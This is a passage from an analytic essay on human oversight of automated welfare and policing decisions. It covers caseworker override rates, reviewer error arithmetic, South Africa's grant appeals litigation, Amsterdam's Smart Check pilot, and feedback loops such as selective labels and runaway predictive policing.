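*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) is a larger study, covering 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service in 2022. An algorithm used 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months, then recommended either searching alone or joining a programme such as coaching or training. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the score behind it, talked to the jobseeker and decided. Jobseekers chose a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so chance largely determined which caseworker they got. Rambjer could therefore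 compare caseworkers who often overrode the algorithm with those who seldom did, with little risk that some had harder cases.

On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases. They overrode more than half of the recommendations to join a programme, but only 9% of the recommendations to search alone. The algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random guessing, and relied heavily on data about people's postcodes.

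The agency wanted programmes to go to the people least likely to find work by themselves, so Rambjer measured how many of those sent to search alone soon had full-time jobs. Only 20% of caseworkers did better on this measure than they would have by following every recommendation from the algorithm. About 5% did better than its original ranking, which the agency had made less accurate by adding cut-offs based on how long people had been unemployed.

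Caseworkers might have had a different aim, such as choosing the people who would benefit most from a programme, but overrides didn't help overall employment either. Compared with no overrides, the average rate of overriding reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

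The caseworkers' reasons are more encouraging. Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance (coaching and job referrals). The table compares the people they then sent to search alone against an estimated average for all jobseekers, about 56% of whom would find full-time work within six months.

| Caseworker's reason | People | Employment compared with average |
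|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 24 points higher |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 7 points higher |
| Declined to take part | 195 | 32 points lower |

These groups differ from the average jobseeker in other ways, and nobody knows how they would have done in the programme. Still, a job offer is useful information that the algorithm may not have had, while reluctance to join a programme is a poor reason to think someone doesn't need one.

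### What an override rate can show

Two offices can have the same override rate but correct very different numbers of errors. For example, each might review 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong, and override 2,000. If one office overrides exactly the wrong decisions, it removes every error. If the other picks at random, about 40 of its overrides fix an error and about 1,960 create one.

The Polish clerks' override rate of just under 1% doesn't by itself prove that they were careless, since it would have been about right if the software had been correct 99% of the time. The reasons they gave for not overriding are much stronger evidence of a problem. Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. But an agency could pass that test by telling each clerk to overturn a few decisions a week.

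Most reviewers fall somewhere between the two offices. Suppose they catch 30% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct outputs:

errors fixed = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 600

errors created = 100,000 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 980

Review increases the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 2,380, although the reviewers leave 99% of the correct outputs alone. There are simply far more correct outputs for them to spoil. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and r the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse, review reduces the number of errors only when

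e × c > (1 − e) × r.

With 2% of outputs wrong and a catch rate of 30%, reviewers would have to keep wrongful reversals below about 0.6%. If they can't get below 1%, they need to catch more than 49% of the errors. The same reviewers would do much better with a worse system:

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors before review | Fixed | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 150 | 995 | 1,345 |
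| 2% | 2,000 | 600 | 980 | 2,380 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 950 | 4,450 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 7,900 |

This weakens the argument that human reviewers make a system acceptable. Reviewers help most when the system is so bad that the agency probably shouldn't be using it, and even then most of the errors remain.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious. Suppose instead that the 600 corrected errors were wrongly stopped benefits, the 980 new ones were wrongful payments, and wrongly stopping a benefit is twice as bad. Review then prevents more harm than it causes, by 1,200 units to 980. An agency could aim for this result by letting reviewers reverse only decisions that go against the person. Review may also have value apart from accuracy, since Article 22 is partly meant to keep a human answerable for the outcome. But a clerk who is held answerable for errors she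 had no real chance of finding becomes a scapegoat of the kind Green describes.

### What improves review

Reviewers need time, and an agency can give them more per file by assigning fewer files. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten people working full time for a year. One person working for a year would have a minute per file. If the agency could pick out 10,000 decisions that contain half of the 2,000 errors, perhaps by looking for scores close to the threshold or conflicting records, that person would have ten minutes for each. Reviewers no better than those in the example would fix 300 errors and create 90, and the extra time might improve their accuracy. The other 1,000 errors would go out unreviewed, so the agency would still need audit samples and appeals to find them.

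Reviewers also need information that the system doesn't have. A clerk who looks at the same data as the program can only repeat its work, probably less well. The Swedish caseworkers learned about job offers by talking to people, and the better American judges seem to have picked out the relevant facts in the case reports. It can also help if reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which improved the results in experiments Green cites. This takes longer and would be wasted effort for a simple calculation, but it suits cases where the rule leaves room for judgment.

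An agency can test whether review works by planting cases whose correct outcome it already knows. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. Measuring how often reviewers wrongly reverse correct outputs takes more files, because at a rate of 1%, 1,000 correct outputs would produce only about ten wrongful reversals. With both rates and an estimate of how often the system is wrong, the agency can check whether its reviewers fix more errors than they create. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. The agency has to keep the planted decisions from taking effect, and the method works badly where officials could reasonably disagree about the correct outcome.

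Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. A clerk who wrongly overrides it has visibly made her own mistake, while one who accepts a wrong output has only followed the system. Some agencies make this imbalance worse by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. The child welfare department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has such a rule, and Green lists it among the measures that researchers should evaluate. The rule might prevent careless overrides, and an evaluation there found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

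An agency could spread the burden more evenly by also asking for reasons in some cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. It could judge reviewers by their results on planted cases and promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong. It would also have to review its daily targets, because if agreeing takes one minute and overriding takes twenty, a clerk who has to finish 200 files a day will agree with the system on nearly all of them.

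## Building feedback that corrects the system

Correcting one person's file doesn't correct the program, and an agency can easily have nobody responsible for telling the designers about the mistake. In a feedback loop, people observe results, compare them with what they intended and use the difference to correct the system.

### The parts of a loop

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" mixes up two meanings. Engineers of remotely operated machines meant a control loop, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. Someone who promises to keep a colleague "in the loop" is only offering information. Wilson and colleagues argue that automated decision systems lack the control loop's return path, so calling them loops makes them sound safer than they are.

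That seems fair as a description of many systems in use. But an agency can build the return path if it puts five parts in place:

1. A signal: information about what happened to people.
2. A standard: what should have happened instead.
3. Someone with the authority to act on the difference.
4. A correction.
5. A check that the correction worked.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) had most of these in June 2020. It had just launched the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults during the pandemic, and it checked applications against government databases. HeraldLIVE's *Sassa to review rejected Covid-19 grant applications* (2020) reports that close to half of the processed applications failed. In more than 70% of the failures, the database listed the applicant as receiving unemployment insurance or qualifying for it. The agency asked for an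 updated database, reconsidered those refusals, and found that 85% of the applicants qualified for the grant. On these figures, it had wrongly refused about 30 of every 100 processed applications.

SASSA was still working out its appeals process at the time, so nobody had to appeal to get this correction. But the fault came back. In a later court case about the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the applicants cited an October 2021 report that the unemployment data were again more than a year old. The last part of the loop, giving someone the job of keeping the database up to date, seems to have been missing.

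The standard that officials compare a signal with matters as much as the signal itself. In March 2023, 14 million people applied for the grant and SASSA approved 8.3 million. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the limit, so by that standard the grant was missing more than half of the people it was for. The National Treasury responded to the fall in approvals by cutting the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. Officials could use the same approval figure to justify finding more recipients or planning for fewer, depending on what they compared it with. A standard can also be out of date. Australia's penalty software, for example, passed its tests against old business rules.

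### Cases, systems and rules

Correcting a mistake can mean changing a single decision, the program, or the rule. Different people are responsible for each, and they work at very different speeds.

| | Correcting a case | Correcting the system | Revising the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Reviewer, objections officer or tribunal | System designers and their managers | Parliament, minister or other policy maker |
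| Rough speed | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| South African example | Approving one person the software wrongly refused | Replacing an out-of-date unemployment database | Raising the income limit |

Agencies get into trouble when they handle a fault at the wrong level. If an old database has caused 100,000 wrong refusals and the agency relies on appeals to correct them, each person has to find out, object and wait, and those who don't object get nothing. It is also a mistake to let clerks soften a harsh rule one file at a time, because the result then depends on which clerk a person gets, and the policy maker may never learn that the rule is harsh.

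So the people who correct cases need a way to pass on what they can't fix. Reviewers could record the cause of every correction, and the agency could require designers to investigate once ten corrections share a cause. If the designers find that they can only fix the problem by choosing between two readings of the law, they should send it to the policy maker. (Ten is an arbitrary number. A system that stops people's income deserves a lower one than a system that sends reminders.)

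### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In what they called police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects some of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and organised groups the means to notice violations, complain and seek a remedy. They argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend much of their time on activities that harm nobody and still miss most violations, while complaints point to something that has upset somebody.

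This works well if the people affected can raise the alarm. An industry association can pay lawyers to read every decision, but someone refused a benefit may not know a computer was involved. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to overseeing AI in American public benefits, describes notices so vague that people can't tell what they would have to prove. People also rarely report mistakes in their own favour. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore hear about some kinds of error much more often than others, and it needs to actively look for the rest.

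For an automated system, the main form of patrol is an audit sample, a set of cases that someone chooses at random and examines independently of the system. It is one of five common signals:

| Signal | What it shows well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | How often decisions are wrong, including errors nobody has noticed | Rare faults, and people who never managed to apply |
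| Appeals | Errors that hurt someone who knows how to object | Errors in people's favour, and people who have given up |
| Complaints | Problems around the decision, such as a form that won't load | People without the time or means to complain |
| Outcome measures | Whether the rule is achieving its purpose | The cause of any failure |
| Automatic alarms | Sudden changes, often within hours | Faults present from the start, and kinds nobody expected |

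Automatic alarms take little effort to set up. In South Africa, for example, an alarm that triggers when a single database causes more than half of all refusals would have gone off in June 2020. But that alarm is easy to design in hindsight, and adding one for every conceivable problem would lead to frequent false alarms. If an agency has 50 independent alarms and each has a 1% chance of going off by accident on a given day, at least one false alarm will occur on about 39% of days, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

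### How many files to check

Audit samples can be surprisingly small. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, checking 299 random cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The size of the caseload hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the same sample size works for 100,000 decisions or 10 million. At an hour per case, one person could check the sample in about eight weeks.

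A sample of 299 decisions with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but that may not be reassuring for a large programme. About 8 million people receive the South African grant, and a 1% error rate among that many decisions would mean 80,000 mistakes. Reviewers would need to check 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one decision in 1,000.

The formula also works only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 30%, like the invented reviewers in the earlier calculations, they need 998 files instead of 299. Auditors, like reviewers, need information that the program didn't have, so they should phone people and ask for documents. They also need to check both approvals and refusals.

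Rare harms to small groups are easier to find by sampling those groups directly. Suppose that one applicant in 200 has recently left foster care, and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong because it can't find their old addresses. Across the whole caseload, that is only one wrong decision in 1,000. A random sample of 299 files would typically include one or two of these applicants and have only a 26% chance of including at least one of the errors. If the agency samples only from this group, 14 files are enough for a 95% chance.

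To check extra files from groups at risk, the agency has to suspect which groups those are and be able to find them in its records. Appeals and complaints help, since three similar letters from care leavers may be enough to justify checking 14 files. The agency also has to weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate, or the extra files from a badly served group would make the whole system look worse than it is.

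Samples of decisions leave out people who never applied. After South Africa tightened the grant's conditions in April 2022 and required people to apply online, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million. Some of the people who stopped applying probably no longer qualified, while others had no smartphone or internet connection. An agency would have to survey the population to tell them apart.

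Checking that a correction worked takes more files than finding the fault. If a correction cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%, the agency needs roughly 1,100 files from before it and another 1,100 from after to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. For a known fault, rerunning the affected cases takes much less work.

### An appeal without new evidence

By 2022 the South African grant had an appeals process, but it was a poor source of feedback. SASSA's software compared applications with government databases and looked for deposits in the applicant's bank account. From August 2022 the income limit was R624 a month. SASSA counted all money that arrived in the account, including money the applicant was holding for someone else.

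A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. The regulations barred appellants from submitting evidence or information they had not given SASSA in the original application, and the application form only had room for answers to its questions. For example, if a woman's cousin had paid rent money through her account, she couldn't send the tribunal a letter from the cousin explaining the payment.

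The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in court. The Treasury defended the bank check partly by arguing that appeals would reduce wrongful exclusions. But the state conceded at the hearing that the appeal was too narrow, and that a proper one should be a complete rehearing with new evidence. On 23 January 2025, Twala declared the ban on new evidence unconstitutional and removed it by deleting the word "not" from "may not submit".

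Beyond appeals, the ruling required SASSA to accept applications at its offices and held that "income" means money people regularly receive from work, business or investments. It also struck down the regulations on the database and bank checks, the income limit and the amount of the grant, and ordered the government to plan increases. Twala also noted that even a broader appeal would leave people waiting far too long for money they needed to live on, which is a good reason to correct the checks themselves.

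The government appealed, which in South African law normally suspends such an order. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November. The Department of Social Development has put its planned replacement for the grant on hold until the court rules. The income limit is still R624, although the food poverty line has risen to R855.

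At the August hearing, Jason Brickhill, counsel for the two groups, said people lodge a million appeals a month and the tribunal refuses 99% of them. He called this a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The department's counsel, Herman van Eeden, answered that applicants learn why they were turned down and can correct the information in the relevant database. The tribunal then checks the databases to see whether they qualified.

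Van Eeden's route could help someone with an old unemployment record, provided the database's owner updates it in time. It doesn't help the woman with the rent money, because her bank recorded the deposit correctly and SASSA misunderstood what it was for.

The 99% figure is weaker evidence than Brickhill suggested, though it doesn't support the government either. A tribunal that consults the same records as the original program will usually reach the same answer, whether or not the refusal was right. The refusal rate could be 99% whether the system makes very few mistakes or a great many. Brickhill also cited estimates that database errors wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. An independent audit could test this by checking a few hundred randomly chosen refused applications against new evidence. Even a sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong refusals to within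 about 10 percentage points.

People may also stop appealing if they expect to lose. John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, told The Citizen that most appellants now realise that "even appealing may not yield positive results". He meant that the checks had improved. But if appeals then fall, a manager could easily take the fall as evidence of fewer errors. A right of appeal also does little for trust by itself. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right to appeal made benefit recipients only slightly more trusting of AI in welfare decisions.

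Appeals can show designers where the program goes wrong only if the tribunal can obtain information the program lacked. The tribunal should also record why each appeal succeeded and send the designers the totals for each reason. If a thousand appeals succeeded because the deposits were money held for relatives, the designers would then know to change how the program treats deposits.

### When corrections come too late

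Corrections can cause new errors if they are too large or rely on old information. Suppose a threshold is too strict, so that an agency refuses 100 more people a month than it should. Each month, officials measure the error and adjust the threshold to remove a fraction k of it. If e(t) is the error in month t, then

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t) = (1 − k) × e(t).

The error shrinks toward zero if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, officials halve the error each month. With k = 1.2, they overshoot, but by less each time.

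Now suppose that the figures take a month to arrive, so officials correct this month's threshold using last month's error:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − 1).

The error now dies out only if k is between 0 and 1. When k is above 0.25, the error swings between too strict and too lenient, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each month. The table uses k = 1.2 and starts in the month the fault appears. Positive numbers are excess refusals, and negative numbers are excess approvals.

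| Month | Error with current figures | Error with figures one month old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | −20 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −140 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −116 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 52 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 191 |

In the right-hand column, officials do nothing in the first month because the old figures show no problem. By month 2 they have overshot slightly, but the latest figures still show 100 excess refusals, so they loosen the threshold by another 120. By month 6 the error is nearly twice its original size, even though the officials followed the policy that worked with current figures. If the figures are two months old, k has to stay below about 0.62.

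Institutions only partly resemble this model. The model fits quantities that officials adjust repeatedly, such as thresholds, inspection rates or staff numbers, but not a coding error that a developer either has or hasn't fixed. Officials can also allow for last month's correction if they remember that it hasn't shown up in the figures yet. That gets harder when different people make successive corrections, or when a minister wants to announce something before the results are available. In practice, nobody knows the exact value of k.

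An agency with old figures should generally make smaller adjustments to the threshold, or wait to see the effect of one before making the next. Waiting leaves people with wrong decisions, so the agency should keep correcting individual cases quickly in the meantime.

South Africa may have overcorrected in this way. The Auditor-General found about 30,000 people who had received the grant while getting other government support. SASSA strengthened its controls in response. In August it also declined about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant, and it then reconsidered its use of the bank test. The agency didn't say that the audit had led to these refusals, and many of the people may not have qualified that month. But if the stricter controls wrongly excluded a tenth of them, they harmed more than six times as many people as the audit had found to be wrongly paid.

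### Many kinds of failure, few overseers

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication), set out a limit on what any controller can do, which he called the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of possible states or actions.

Suppose a system can fail in D different ways, an overseer has R possible responses, and any single response has a different result for each failure. Each response can then produce the desired result for at most one kind of failure, so the overseer can correct at most R kinds. With 12 kinds of failure and three responses, the overseer can correct at most three. The overseer also can't reduce the number of different results below D / R, which is four in this example.

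The South African tribunal is close to an extreme case, since its main response was to check the databases again. Possible failures included an old unemployment record, a transfer within a household that the bank check counted twice, and an income that changed from month to month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by a legal scholar whose organisation has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, adds temporary loans to this list. Checking again could fix only the error from the old unemployment record, and only if someone had updated that record.

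Hiring more overseers doesn't help much if they all have the same limited powers. If ten people can only rerun the program, the agency still has only one way to respond. It can respond in more ways if it gives people different skills and powers, so that one can accept new evidence, another can correct a database and a third can pause a class of decisions.

An agency can also reduce the variety of failures by handing some cases to staff, as the Dutch child benefit program does with many cross-border cases. Front-line staff can handle the common problems themselves and pass only unfamiliar ones to a small central team, which then has fewer kinds of failure to deal with.

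Overseers also have to tell the failures apart. If a manager sees only the override rate and the number of appeals, and reads each as either normal or high, the manager can distinguish at most four situations. The manager can't tell an old database from a misread deposit if both raise the number of appeals.

The law is less restrictive when one response works for many failures, because its assumption about different results no longer holds. For example, continuing payments during an appeal protects a family whatever caused the error. Broad remedies like this are very useful for individual cases, but repairing the system is harder, since a new database doesn't fix misread deposits. Having enough responses is also necessary but not sufficient, because an overseer can still choose the wrong one.

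### A pilot that ended a project

Amsterdam ran its feedback loop before putting a system into regular use. The city built a model called Smart Check to better decide which welfare applications needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that in 2023, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials described the model to journalists as a "fair" algorithm.

The model learned from past applications and used 15 pieces of information about things such as family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. It labelled each new application as worth investigating or not, and an enforcement employee then checked the label. The pilot ran from April to July 2023. The City of Amsterdam said in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register that it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for the people of the city.

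Amsterdam had hoped that its welfare AI would lead to fewer investigations and more rejected applications. The pilot mostly produced more investigations, and the model performed worse than it had in development. Designers had tried to remove bias found in an earlier version, but bias reappeared in the opposite direction, against groups that the earlier version had treated relatively well. The city abandoned the project, as Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports.

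In Amsterdam, every part of the loop worked well enough to stop a bad system. The signal came from live applications, and the city had stated beforehand what it wanted and had the authority to end the project. Australian officials also had clear test results against Robodebt before it began, but launched it anyway. It probably helped Amsterdam that nobody had promised savings that depended on the model, or at least that officials could abandon a pilot without embarrassment.

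Investigators looked into the applications that Smart Check flagged, so the city could see how often a flag was wrong. It had no comparable information about the applications that the model cleared, so it couldn't tell how many of them should have been flagged. Investigating a random sample of the cleared applications would have provided this information, though it would also have bothered some people whom nobody suspected. The model was failing on other measures, so the city could reject it without this information, but it would have needed the information to approve a model.

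A pilot also can't settle whether a city should score its welfare applicants at all. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had been informally advising Amsterdam for nearly two years, almost fell off his chair when he heard about the plan to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. Better pilot results wouldn't have answered someone who objects to the whole idea. The city council should decide whether to score applicants before anyone spends money on a model.

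### What wider participation adds

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want many more people to take part in oversight, including benefit recipients and their advocates, agency staff who use the system, and the developers who build it. They want all of these people to contribute from the first discussion of the problem until the agency retires the system. Their guide also calls for enough money and staff, training, and tools that show people the right information in time.

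Feedback from recipients would improve error correction the most. If software matches someone to another person's record, for example, the recipient knows at once that the record is wrong, while an official may see nothing odd about it. Talking to recipients before launch could also reveal problems that no audit of decisions would find, such as people being unable to use an online form. The guide notes that American agencies don't always have to invite public comment, and when they do, they usually invite it only after finalising their plans. By then the plans are unlikely to change much.

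Participation is less useful as a standard because the participants may want different things. Recipients may think a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a wrong payment, while a finance ministry may think the two are equally bad. The guide advises agencies to monitor whether oversight brings the benefits they want, such as fewer harmful or biased decisions. To follow this advice, someone with authority over the rule still has to choose an acceptable error rate and say how serious each kind of error is. Early consultation is a good time to debate those numbers.

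The guide rightly defines oversight as actual power, including the power to modify, suspend or end a system. It also observes that the caseworkers best placed to notice problems usually have little say over the agency's wider practices, and it asks agencies to seek and credit their input. That may not be enough, because an agency can listen to caseworkers and change nothing, which would leave them with what Wilson and colleagues call an information loop. A firmer rule would require a named manager to investigate when several caseworkers report the same fault, and to publish an answer within, say, 30 days.

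The guide's advice on corrections fits the Amsterdam case well. It recommends that agencies keep discussing whether AI is the right tool, even after deployment, so ending the system remains a possible correction. It also recommends that they keep monitoring the system and include feedback from the people affected, which would help an agency check whether a repair had worked.

All this takes time and money, and many agencies automate because they are short of both. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research doesn't show which oversight techniques work best for public benefits. An agency that can't afford everything in the guide should probably pay for a regular audit sample first, since without an error rate it can't tell whether the consultations, tools and training are improving its decisions.

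## Feedback that confirms the system's own errors

A system that selects whom to inspect or where to send officers also determines which facts the agency collects. If those selections are wrong, the new records may seem to confirm them, and designers who retrain the model on those records repeat the mistake. An agency therefore can't learn the system's error rate just by running it for longer and keeping more records.

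### The cases nobody inspects

Amsterdam couldn't tell how many of the welfare applications its model cleared should have been investigated. If a system runs for years, a gap like this can make a failing model look better and better. Suppose an agency inspects the 1,000 highest-scoring people out of 10,000 each year, and its designers retrain the model on the results. The model improves at finding the kind of violation inspectors already know, while a new kind spreads among people with low scores. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

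| Year | People inspected | Violations found | Hit rate | Violations missed | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 700 | 86% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1,000 | 84% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1,500 | 80% |

The agency sees the hit rate rise from 30% to 50%, but it can't see the last two columns, where missed violations more than double and true accuracy falls.

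Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as

Y = Z × Y*

Here Y* is 1 if a person broke the rule, Z is 1 if someone checked, and Y is the entry in the records. A violator whom nobody checks gets a 0, the same as an honest person who passed an inspection. Designers who trained a model on Y alone in year 3 would give it 1,500 violators as examples of honest people.

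Recording Z as well helps, but it doesn't recover the missing outcomes. Analysts can estimate the true figures if two conditions hold. Among people who look the same in the data, inspection must not depend on who broke the rule, and everyone must have had some chance of being inspected. An agency that inspects only people above a threshold fails the second condition.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help either. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true outcome always equals the score, so the true average is 0.5. Auditors check every case above 0.5 but only a small share of the rest. If that share is one in ten, the audited cases average about 0.70. Auditing ten times as many cases in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.70. To recover the true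 average, the auditors have to count each audited low-scoring case ten times, because it had only a one in ten chance of being checked.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The company PredPol adapted its algorithm from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police find crime largely where they look.

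Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the consequences for one officer and two districts, A and B:

1. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
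4. If the officer finds one, a new ball of that district's colour goes into the urn.

Police are therefore sent to places where they have already recorded crime, and they record new crime in the places they patrol. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols between them depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck, and police can never tell from the records that the rates are equal.

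Now suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If B currently has a share s of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

11s / (11s + 10(1 − s)).

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, so its share of the total keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52.4% of them.

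This can take a very long time. Ignoring luck, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour needs about 14,000 more discoveries before B's share reaches 60%. At one visit a day, that would take the officer more than 350 years. The process is much faster if the districts differ more or if old records expire. In a simulation with estimated drug-use rates for two Oakland districts, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, almost all patrols ended up in the busier district within 1,000 days, although its proportional share was only 56.7%. If a department always patrolled the district with the most records, and one district started with 101 records and the other with 100, it would never send an officer to the second, even if that district had more crime.

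Ensign and colleagues correct the records by adjusting for how likely the police were to make each discovery. Suppose officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and the crime rate is 10% in both. They will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 and 1 / 0.1 = 10, which correctly shows the districts as equal. The paper's method randomly discards 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B, which has the same effect. In the simulations, this kept patrols close to the true proportions.

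The correction needs some patrols in every district because it divides by how often each district is patrolled. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the officer is. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is still too many but far from all. The calculation assumes that people in both districts report crime equally reliably.

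### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The urn model grew out of an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

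To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% more crimes to the algorithm's data in the places it sent officers. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places then widened over the year. Lum later pointed out in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this result doesn't depend on biased starting data, because even representative records become unrepresentative once officers find extra crime in the places the algorithm selects.

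Both studies are models and don't measure what any police force did. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study didn't involve predictions that a police department had used. The 20% figure was an assumption, and PredPol didn't offer predictions of drug crime.

The best field evidence against this worry comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 target areas, and whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose them was random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in each ethnic group's share of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the areas and days when the analyst did.

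That is reassuring about this system, which predicted burglary and car crime from incidents mostly reported by the public. But the trial compared it with human analysts, whose maps may have been biased too. The trial also ran for less than a year in each division and switched between methods from day to day, so it was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up slowly. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

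In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simple crime maps, had feedback problems similar to those of predictive policing. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the loop sent extra officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. A department therefore can't assume that another city's findings apply to it, or that dropping the software would break the loop.

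### When people respond to the prediction

In the urn model, patrols change what police record but not how much crime there is. Predictions can also change behaviour. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

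Designers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In repeated retraining, they put a model into use, collect the data that people produce under it, fit the best model to those data, put that one into use and start again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

- **ε (epsilon)** is the sensitivity of the data: the most that they can shift when the model changes by one unit.
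- **γ (gamma)** describes how sharply the penalty for prediction errors curves upward around the best model. A high value means that the data clearly favour one model.
- **β (beta)** is a limit on how quickly the slope of that penalty changes when the model or the data change.

Retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the model. If the penalty is the squared prediction error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

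For example, suppose a job centre predicts how many appointments its clients will miss each month, and schedules more appointments when the prediction is high. Clients would miss 10 if the centre predicted none, and each predicted miss causes ε extra ones. The model is a single number, θ, which designers reset every month to the latest count:

θ(t + 1) = 10 + ε × θ(t).

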